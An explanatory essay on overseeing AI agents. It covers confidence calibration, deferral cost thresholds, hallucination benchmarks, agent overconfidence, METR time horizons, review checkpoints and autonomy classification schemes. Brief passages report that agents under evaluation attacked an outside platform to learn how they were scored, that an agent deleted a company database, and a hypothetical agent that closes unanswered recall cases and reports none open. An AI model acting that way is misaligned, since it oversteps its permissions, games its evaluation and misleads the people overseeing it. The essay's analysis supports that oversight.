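A well-calibrated model's confidence estimates can still be useless. If 3% of all letters are wrong and the model gives every one 97% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the pharmacist decide which letters to read. The model also has to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

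### When to send a case to a person

Suppose a wrong letter about medicines costs the retailer $500 on average, and a review by the pharmacist costs $5. Sending a letter unread then costs the chance of an error times $500. Having it reviewed costs $5, if the pharmacist catches every error. The retailer should therefore defer a letter when:

> chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives a threshold of $5 / $500, or 1%.

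The system estimates the chance of error, but the owner has to supply the costs, which vary between letters. If a wrong delivery date costs $20, a letter needs review when its chance of error is above 25%. If a wrong dose for a child costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%, and the pharmacist should read practically every such letter, whatever confidence the model reports.

The rule fails if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the model estimates a 0.8% chance of error when the true figure is 4%. The expected cost of an error appears to be $4, less than the $5 price of a review, so the retailer sends the letter without one. The true expected cost is $20, so the retailer loses an expected $15 by skipping the review. Over 1,000 such letters, the retailer expects 8 errors and gets 40. It saves $5,000 on reviews but pays $20,000 for the errors.

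If the model instead reports 4% when the truth is 0.8%, the retailer spends $5 to avoid an expected cost of $4, a net loss of $1. Overconfidence costs 15 times as much as excessive doubt in this example.

A published calibration score may not reveal the problem. Researchers often calculate the ECE with ten groups of equal width, so the top group contains every answer with at least 90% confidence. A model that reports 99.2% confidence and is right 96% of the time has an ECE of 0.032. That would be an excellent result in most studies, but the model does not meet the retailer's threshold.

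The rule also has to allow for reviewers who miss errors. A review is worth only the errors it stops:

> chance of error × share of errors the reviewer stops × cost of an error > cost of review

If the reviewer stops 68% of errors, as in the earlier supervision example, the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.5%, and reviewing a letter with a 4% chance of error saves $8.60 instead of $15. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of good letters, and a spoiled letter costs as much as a wrong one, each review costs almost $5 more and the threshold rises to about 2.9%.

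The rule therefore sends out more letters unread when the reviewer is worse. That makes sense only if review and sending are the only choices. If a letter is too risky to send and the reviewer can't check it reliably, the retailer needs a better reviewer or should stop letting the model answer such letters.

### How often models guess

The simplest way for a model to defer is to reply that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess instead, using difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which include those it answered partially or refused to answer. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

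The November figure below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | October 2026 | 11% |
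| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | October 2026 | 4% |

Calculating how many wrong answers a model gives also requires knowing how many it gets right. Carbon got 58% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, so about 5% of all its answers were wrong. Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. If the retailer sent every question a model hadn't answered fully to the pharmacist, Carbon would save about 12 reviews per 100 questions compared with Argon, or $60, but it would make two or three more errors, which cost $500 each.

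A model can also guess often and still rank first if it gets enough questions right, because it then has fewer left to guess on. Claude Fable 5.2 has the benchmark's highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, at 67. It got 79% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 12% wrong, more than half of those it failed to get right.

The rate also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon's rate as 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The retailer should therefore test the model at the setting it will use.

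Models guess partly because of how people grade them. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched the benchmark, most tests reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, so a model does best by attempting every question. Under the net score, a guess improves the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. But the retailer needs the model to be more than 99% sure before it sends a letter about medicines, so a model that guesses optimally by the benchmark's rules would be far too willing to answer those letters. Accuracy on the benchmark's questions still counts for 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding wrong guesses for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

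Figures from different testers are rarely comparable. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its reported hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and described the changes as fixes. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model at maximum effort. Both figures may be correct for the test questions and definition of hallucination used, but neither measures the share of the retailer's letters that will be wrong.

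### Confidence during long tasks

An agent that works for an hour must judge a whole chain of actions. In 2025, Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that language models were overconfident about their chances of success on coding tasks, and later studies found the same. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

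| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviews were also poor at separating good work from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began tended to be slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing agent more confident, so it gives less consideration to how hard the task is.

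A drop in confidence partway through a task was no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, by about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed. A rule to alert a person whenever confidence fell would have triggered in almost every run.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the work was correct, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost per review. In one task that ended in failure, the agent estimated an 85% chance of success in the ordinary review because a one-line change looked sensible. When asked to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%.

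These models are about a year old, and newer ones complete more of such tasks, so the gap may have changed. The type of task also makes a large difference. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on research questions, most of which required long web searches, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The agent's confidence after it had finished separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. This may be because a research agent can often find a page that confirms its answer, while a programming agent in the other study couldn't run the tests that decided whether its work was correct.

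Li and colleagues' agents were much worse at predicting failure early in a run. Halfway through, none of the signals tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, on average 8.5 times per run in one set of questions, and their confidence in a lead they later dropped was a poor indicator of whether the final answer would be correct.

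Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This is sensible when the agent only reads web pages, but an agent that can delete a database may do so long before its confidence becomes informative.

Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a version of the Brier score to reward a small agent for reporting confidence that matched the outcome. In a simulated household, the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the mailbox, such a model might flag a difficult question about kidney disease but miss its own mistake in an easy letter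 about cough syrup.

A good score for the trained confidence can be misleading. In tests on recorded runs, a formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments. Longer runs are more likely to fail, and an overseer can see how long a run is without asking the agent. Hathidara found that the trained confidence still carried some information after correcting for length.

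Another approach uses a separate program to judge whether the agent is likely to be wrong. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a calibrator that examines the agent's entire run instead of only its final output. The calibrator requires runs with known outcomes, which are expensive to produce because the agent must complete each run and a person often has to grade it.

### How often an agent stops to ask

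Confidence estimates are of little use if the agent never acts on them. Anthropic's 2026 study of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted.

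This is some evidence that the agent tends to stop when it is uncertain. But many stops had little to do with the chance of a mistake. In Anthropic's breakdown, the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect test results or diagnostic information in 21%, and to get missing passwords or access in 12%. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%.

In 32% of interruptions, as classified by Anthropic's own model, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. The agent probably should have asked for input in some of these cases. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

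The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks at the right time. An agent that asks more often may be more careful, or it may just ask more unnecessary questions. To tell which, an assessor would need to know how many of its mistakes it made without asking first, and how many of its questions led it to change what it did.

### When the judgement fails for the same reason as the work

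A serious objection to relying on self-assessment is that a system's judgement of its work can fail for the same reason as the work itself. When the model tells the customer whose tablets are not on record that the syrup is safe, it also reports high confidence, because the answer is correct given the information it has. Neither rechecking the draft nor improving the model's average calibration will reveal the error in this letter.

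A model can also miss its own errors because of its training. If it has learned an outdated maximum dose, it will use that dose both to write the letter and to check it. Asking the same model several times is a weak test, since the strongest models tend to repeat their mistakes.

Kaddour and colleagues found that different models can make the same wrong predictions. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Overconfidence partly explains this, because models that nearly always predict success will agree on nearly every hard task. When the prompt asked the models to look for faults, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a letter is safe unless the retailer knows how often the models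 make the same mistake.

Favouritism towards its own work is a less convincing explanation for a model's overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about their own solutions and each other's.

Kaddour and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language models have difficulty correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback and often do worse after trying. An independent check has to add something the system lacks. In the mailbox, this could be a fixed table of drug interactions or a pharmacist who telephones the customer to ask about other tablets, and the model's own assessment of its letter can't replace either.

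### Using self-assessment to direct scarce attention

Given this objection, the pharmacist shouldn't stop checking just because the system's confidence is high. The confidence estimates still have some value, because the pharmacist can't read everything and needs a way to choose what to check.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 letters are wrong and the pharmacist has time to check 500. A random selection of 500 would contain about 15 of the errors. If the 500 letters with the lowest confidence are wrong five times as often as average, they contain 75. Checking those letters would therefore catch about 60 more errors in the same time, even though the model's confidence is far from a perfect guide to which letters are wrong.

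The other 225 errors still go out in the post. The model was more confident about these, and they probably include most of the errors it could not detect. If the pharmacist reads only the deferred letters, the retailer will learn how often the model defers without good reason, but not how often it fails to defer when it should. Complaints will reveal a few of the errors in the other letters, perhaps after a customer has taken the wrong dose.

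The estimates can therefore decide who gets the pharmacist's attention first, as long as somebody else keeps checking the estimates.

### Known cases and random samples

The retailer can begin with letters it already knows how to handle correctly. Some should be answerable from the records, some should lack a vital fact, and others should fall outside the operating domain. The system should ask or defer on the last two groups, but this would be counted as a failure if the test gave credit only for answers. Some public tests allow for this. For example, Artificial Analysis has an index of models that make decisions, which includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

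The retailer should count both the errors the model sent and the letters it deferred unnecessarily. A model that deferred everything would send no errors, but would leave the pharmacist with 10,000 letters. The test should also record the model's confidence, so that the retailer can check whether a stated probability of 0.8% matches the observed rate.

Known cases cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. To find others, the retailer has to check a random sample of the letters the model did not defer. It should group letters with similar estimates and sample each group separately. If the letters marked 0.8% make up a tenth of the mail, a general sample of 300 would contain only about 30 of them.

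Suppose the pharmacist checks 300 of those letters and recognises every error. The sample should contain two or three errors if the model's estimate is right, and about 12 if the true rate is 4%. An alarm set at seven errors would detect the 4% rate about 96% of the time, and would go off by mistake about 1% of the time if the estimate was right. At $5 a letter, the check costs $1,500, compared with the $15,000 the retailer would lose on every 1,000 letters it wrongly sent unread. A sample this size can't distinguish an error rate of 0.8% from one of 1%, but that difference costs the retailer very little.

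If the letters marked 0.8% turn out to be wrong 4% of the time, the retailer can treat that mark as 4% from then on. Kaddour and colleagues made this kind of correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, which lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction doesn't help the model tell its good letters from its bad ones. All the letters with that mark now exceed the threshold, so the pharmacist has to read them all. The retailer should also repeat the sample for each new version of the model.

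The selection of letters must not depend on the model, and the pharmacist should judge each letter before seeing the model's confidence, because a high confidence figure could influence the judgment meant to test it. The pharmacist also needs more information than the model had, so somebody should phone the customer about at least some of the sampled letters.

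## Persistence, planning and choice of goals

A pharmacist can check a random sample of letters because each letter is a finished piece of work. Sampling is harder when an agent spends weeks on one job. Suppose the retailer tells an agent to handle the cough syrup recall. The agent looks up who bought the syrup, warns them, refunds them and reminds the ones who don't reply. Its work on the tenth day depends on the list of buyers it drew up on the first, so a mistake in the list affects everything it does afterwards.

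### What separates an agent from a system that answers and stops

An agent may keep running after a task is over, break a goal into its own steps, act without a request and, at the extreme, change its goals. Persistence and planning can occur separately, since a thermostat runs for years without planning, and a chess program plans many moves ahead but stops when the game ends. *Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins* lists persistence, proactivity and deliberativeness as separate properties that engineers associate with software agents.

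Persistence gives rare errors more time to happen. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake each day, the chance of at least one is about 3% over a month and 31% over a year. People also forget about agents. For example, an agent started during a product recall might still be able to issue refunds two months after the recall ends, when the employee who started it has moved to another department. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists persistence, capability, autonomy and access among the conditions for catastrophic harm by an AI system acting alone, but doesn't treat any of them as sufficient by itself.

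Planning means finding a course of action that reaches a target and avoids bad outcomes, whatever happens outside the agent's control. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes it as a search through the possible states of the surroundings. In the recall, the target is for every buyer to know about the danger, a customer getting two refunds is a bad outcome, and the agent can't control who replies. A designer can work out a thermostat's whole behaviour in advance, but agents in complex surroundings plan only a limited distance ahead and revise the plan as they go. An employee overseeing the recall therefore has no complete plan to read on the first day.

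Actions that nobody requested are harder to judge than replies. An employee can compare a reply with the customer's letter. But if the agent sends a reminder on its own initiative, the employee has to compare it with the retailer's instruction instead, which may be as vague as "deal with the recall".

### Whether agents that write subgoals choose their own goals

In the strict ISO/IEC sense, an agent is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or domain of use. Persistence, planning and initiative don't meet this requirement, because an agent can have all three while pursuing a goal that somebody else set.

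Subgoals are a less clear case. Sifakis separates planning from "goal management", which is choosing the most appropriate of several possible goals. A chess robot does both. It chooses between strategies, which are subgoals in a hierarchy, but the rules of chess still determine what counts as winning. The case is similar when the recall agent adds "find missing addresses" to its list.

By this reasoning, the agents of 2026 that write their own subgoals aren't autonomous in the strict sense, at least as they are ordinarily used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

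This answer is weak because a goal can be very broad. If the retailer told an agent to "increase profits", the agent could start selling pet insurance without changing its goal. It would still count as heteronomous, even though it made nearly every decision that matters. An overseer therefore learns more from how broad the assigned goal is than from whether the agent could change it.

Subgoals can also depart from the assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked an outside platform, and METR's investigation found that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An agent that leaves its assigned domain seems better described as having broken a limit than as autonomous, although ISO/IEC's definition covers the domain of use as well as the goal and, read literally, might include any such agent. Labelling the agent with a higher automation level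 would hide a failure of control that its owner needs to fix.

### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, then:

> chance that all 100 steps succeed = 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

The chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 90%. Suppose an employee checks the work every ten steps, and the agent repeats any block of ten that contains an error. If the employee finds every error, the whole job ends up right, and the agent runs 111 steps on average. If the employee checked only at the end and the agent started over after each failure, it would run 273 steps on average.

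Employees don't find every error. The table assumes that a check finds 68% of faulty blocks, in line with the earlier supervision example, and never rejects good work.

| When the employee checks | Average number of checks | Average steps run | Chance that the accepted job has no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 37% |
| Once, at the end | 1.8 | 176 | 64% |
| Every ten steps | 11 | 107 | 72% |
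| Every step | 101 | 101 | 72% |

Checking after every step takes about nine times as many checks as checking after every ten, and the result is hardly any better. The single check at the end probably looks better here than it would in practice, because few people could review 100 steps as carefully as ten. The table's figures also hold only if repeating a block is harmless, which it wouldn't be if the block included sending letters, because customers would get them twice.

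In practice, errors are often not independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands the task at the start of 1% of jobs, for example by misreading the recall notice, and this spoils every step, while the other 99% of jobs go perfectly. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but all 100 steps succeed in 99% of jobs instead of 37%. Checks help much less with the jobs that fail, because the agent is likely to misread the notice again when it repeats a block, and an employee who overlooked the misunderstanding at step 10 will probably overlook it at step 20.

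Errors can also cause more errors, as when a wrong list of buyers leads to wrong refunds. But the agent may repair some of them. If an email bounces, the agent can look up the customer's new address, and the job succeeds even though a step failed. A retailer therefore has to test the agent on whole jobs, because it can't calculate how reliable the agent is on a long job from its reliability on single steps.

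### METR's measurements of task length

METR tests agents on whole tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. It measures how long each task takes people, or estimates this where it has no measurement, and has each model attempt the tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

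The horizon measures how long a task would take a person. Agents usually work much faster, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task during its overseer's lunch break.

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
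| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals are widest for the strongest models because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. None of the tasks took over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is well above the length of any task METR had tested.

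A few tasks can shift a model's estimated time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet originally got a horizon of 59 minutes, although it solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. The curve is also based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

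The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters because overseers need to know what an agent can do now more than how fast agents are improving.

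METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capabilities kept growing exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

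### From a 50% horizon to real work

Few retailers would accept a recall that goes wrong half the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures also test the assumption of independent errors. If errors came at a constant rate, then:

> 80% horizon = 50% horizon × log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × 50% horizon

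A constant error rate would predict about 44 minutes. The measured figure is much lower, so the agent failed more of the short tasks than a constant error rate predicts. Some tasks are probably hard for an agent for reasons other than their length.

OpenAI's data on its own research work fit this explanation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A manager who knew only a task's length could not predict most of that difference.

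Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios for September imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These comparisons are rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to use an agent's benchmark horizon to decide how long it can run unsupervised.

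Google DeepMind also reported, in October 2026, that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise found that people remained involved even as AI took over some components of AI research. The 88% figure shows that most code changes at one of the leading developers weren't the work of an agent working alone. It can't be converted into a task length, however, because a person might contribute one sentence to a change or rewrite half of it.

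### Approving steps, plans, checkpoints and results

People can review an agent's work at several points, and each one leaves different errors undetected.

| What a person reviews | In the recall | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Each letter and refund before it goes out | Steps the agent never proposes; harm that only shows in the total |
| The plan | The list of subgoals before work starts | Mistakes in carrying out the plan; subgoals the agent adds later |
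| Checkpoints | The work so far, at agreed pauses | Harm between pauses; a misunderstanding that runs through all the work |
| The result | The final report and the accounts | Harm along the way; anything the report leaves out |

Suppose the agent looks for buyers only in the online order database, although some customers ordered by telephone. An employee who approves every step will see 280 correct letters and no mistake, even with unlimited time. The omission is easier to spot in the plan, which includes the line "find buyers in the online order database". In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than individual actions, which suggests that people find more to object to in a plan, although plans may also contain more that is worth rejecting.

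Approval of the plan doesn't cover subgoals the agent adds later. Two weeks into the recall, 40 customers haven't replied. The retailer has asked for all recall cases to be closed by the end of the month, so the agent adds a subgoal, "close cases with no reply". The final report lists no open cases, so an employee who reviews only the result will think the recall went well. A checkpoint would expose the problem if it showed every subgoal the agent had added since the previous checkpoint.

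Checkpoints at regular intervals can fall in the wrong places. If the agent sends the warnings at step 37, an employee who checks at steps 30 and 40 will miss the last chance to correct them. The retailer should put one checkpoint just before the letters go out and another before the refunds. At each one, the employee should compare the work with the original recall notice. If they compare it only with the previous checkpoint, they may not notice small departures adding up.

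How well result review works depends on what the reviewer tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. An expert may therefore reject an agent's work even when it passes the tests. Result review works best when nothing has been sent out yet, as with a folder of draft letters.

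### Time limits, budgets and expiry dates

Limits on an agent's run don't depend on anyone noticing an error. They cap how far an undetected one can go.

A time limit stops an agent that nobody is watching any more, but a fast agent can do serious damage before the limit expires. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped it. A cap on the number of actions is often tighter. If 280 customers bought the syrup, the retailer could allow 300 letters, and an agent that mistakenly started writing to all 50,000 customers would stop after 300. The cap would not prevent the agent from sending the wrong advice to all 280 buyers.

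Budgets can cover refunds, purchases and the cost of running the agent itself. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so an agent left running by mistake can be expensive even if it does no damage. The budget has to apply to the whole job. If the agent can start ten helpers and each gets its own $2,000 refund limit, the retailer has allowed $20,000 in refunds.

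An expiry date limits what the agent can do if it is still running in December. The retailer can grant the refund permission until 31 October, after which an employee has to renew it. The expiry should apply to the passwords and access tokens as well as to the agent's program, because the agent may have scheduled a task that runs after the program has stopped. If the recall takes longer than planned, customers who write on 1 November will wait for their money until someone renews the permission. A reminder a week before the expiry date prevents most of these delays. The employee who gets it should have to state why the agent still needs the permission, or renewal will soon become another request that people approve without reading.

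## Combining the properties into a level or a profile

An employee renewing an AI agent's permission needs to consider all the agent's properties together, including how fast it acts, whether it changes in use and who is watching it. A ladder, such as the ISO/IEC levels of automation, combines such properties into one level, while a profile scores each one separately. A ladder is quicker to read, but two systems at the same level can need very different oversight.

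### Switches, ladders and matrices

In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed how organisations classify AI systems when deciding which ones need extra governance, and found three models. A switch is a yes-or-no test, such as whether a system can make decisions and adapt to its context. A ladder sorts systems into ranked levels. A matrix describes each system along several dimensions, so a profile is a kind of matrix. The table summarises how they judged the models.

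| Model | Fit for purpose | Simple and clear | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Often covers too many systems or too few | Yes, even for non-experts | Depends on the features it tests |
| Ladder | Yes, because it ranks the risk of each use | Less so, because someone has to assess the risk first | Yes |
| Matrix | Yes, because it can point to suitable precautions | No, and it takes a lot of staff time | Less so, because technical categories go out of date |

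The ladder in this comparison ranks uses by possible harm, not by autonomy. The main example is a German proposal with five levels, from uses with negligible potential for harm, which need no special measures, to uses that the state should at least partly ban. Such a ladder is more stable than a ladder of automation because it doesn't depend on the technology. Carmakers already use labels like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of uncertainty about the definition of Level 3, as Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) note in *INSYTE*.

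### ALFUS and the five user roles

An early profile is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a 2005 project for NIST, the US standards institute. Its three axes are mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from a human operator. A robot mower on a fenced lawn and a rescue robot in a collapsed building might be equally independent, but the rescue robot would score higher on the other two axes.

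Independence is hard to measure. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, describes a method by Meakin that compares the number of changes in a system's surroundings with the number of times a supervisor interacts with it. If there are 100 changes and five interactions, the system is rated 95% independent. That figure would rise to 100% if the supervisor left, even though the system would be no more capable.

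Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a ladder based on the role of the agent's user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works |
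| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can do nothing except switch the agent off |

On this view, developers choose an agent's level, and capability doesn't determine it. A very capable agent has a low level if it must consult the user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a high level if it runs all day without supervision.

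The user can also be another AI agent, so an agent at level 4 might get all its approvals from software. Anyone who relies on the level to judge human oversight has to check whether the user is a person.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level by letting it try a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a user gives it more help in each round until it succeeds. The test doesn't quite match the definition of the levels, because an unreliable agent would be rated below level 5 even if its owner lets it run with nobody involved.

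They also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. It is less clear what should happen when an agent's behaviour changes because of notes it has written itself.

### INSYTE and other profiles

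INSYTE is a profile with eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. Porter and colleagues group them into four pairs:

- **Design.** Underspecification is how little of the system's task its engineers have written down as explicit rules. Adaptiveness is how well it copes with uncertainty and change.
- **Functionality.** Breadth is the range of tasks it performs, and depth is how complex they are.
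- **Environment.** Diversity is how many kinds of things surround the system and how much they interact. Dynamism is how often, how fast and how much the surroundings change.
- **Independence.** The last two scores measure how far the system works without human intervention and without human monitoring. They are separate because a system may rarely need correction but still need frequent monitoring, for example to comply with the law.

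An online tool draws the eight scores as a shape on a radar chart. There are 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.68 million, possible combinations.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent affects the world), goal complexity and generality. Porter and colleagues criticise this kind of profile for combining freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight, and for not scoring adaptiveness explicitly. The efficacy score also depends on how significant the agent's effects are, so it includes some of the possible harm as well as the agent's own properties.

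*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups existing tests of agents under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (whether an agent stays consistent across its memory, context and intentions). The survey is mainly a guide to measurement. For example, one index for tool use gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Such a figure depends less on an assessor's judgement than an INSYTE score does. However, it measures how well an agent performs, and overseers also need to know what the agent does when nobody steps in.

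### Inferring a level from behaviour

All these schemes require some knowledge of the system. An observer who meets an unfamiliar vehicle or drone may have none, so Pittman proposes to infer its level from its actions:

> L = ε(ΣH<sub>a</sub>, ΣO<sub>a</sub>), with both sums running from time 0 to time T

H<sub>a</sub> stands for actions recorded from people doing the task, and O<sub>a</sub> for the system's observed actions. The function ε is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A score below 2 means level 1, and each further point adds a level, up to level 5 for scores from 5.0 to 5.9. A system is supposed to be more autonomous when its behavior differs more from a person's.

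This assumption is doubtful. Suppose an engineer repairs a server in four steps: read the alert, check the log, restart the service, and test it. A program that takes the same steps with nobody watching has an edit distance of 0 and gets level 1. If each extra action counts as one edit, a faulty program that restarts the service five times instead of once has a distance of 4 and gets level 4. The measure therefore seems better at detecting unusual behaviour than at detecting independence. Pittman presents it as a theoretical proposal and hasn't tested it. It also works only for actions that have a recorded human equivalent.

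### What the schemes cover

The table shows how far each scheme covers the properties discussed so far. "Partly" means that a scheme addresses a property but doesn't score it directly.

| Property | ALFUS | User roles | INSYTE | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Lassiter and Bent | Pittman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Situated understanding | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
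| Responsiveness | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Adaptability | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Self-assessment | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Persistence | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Planning and goals | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

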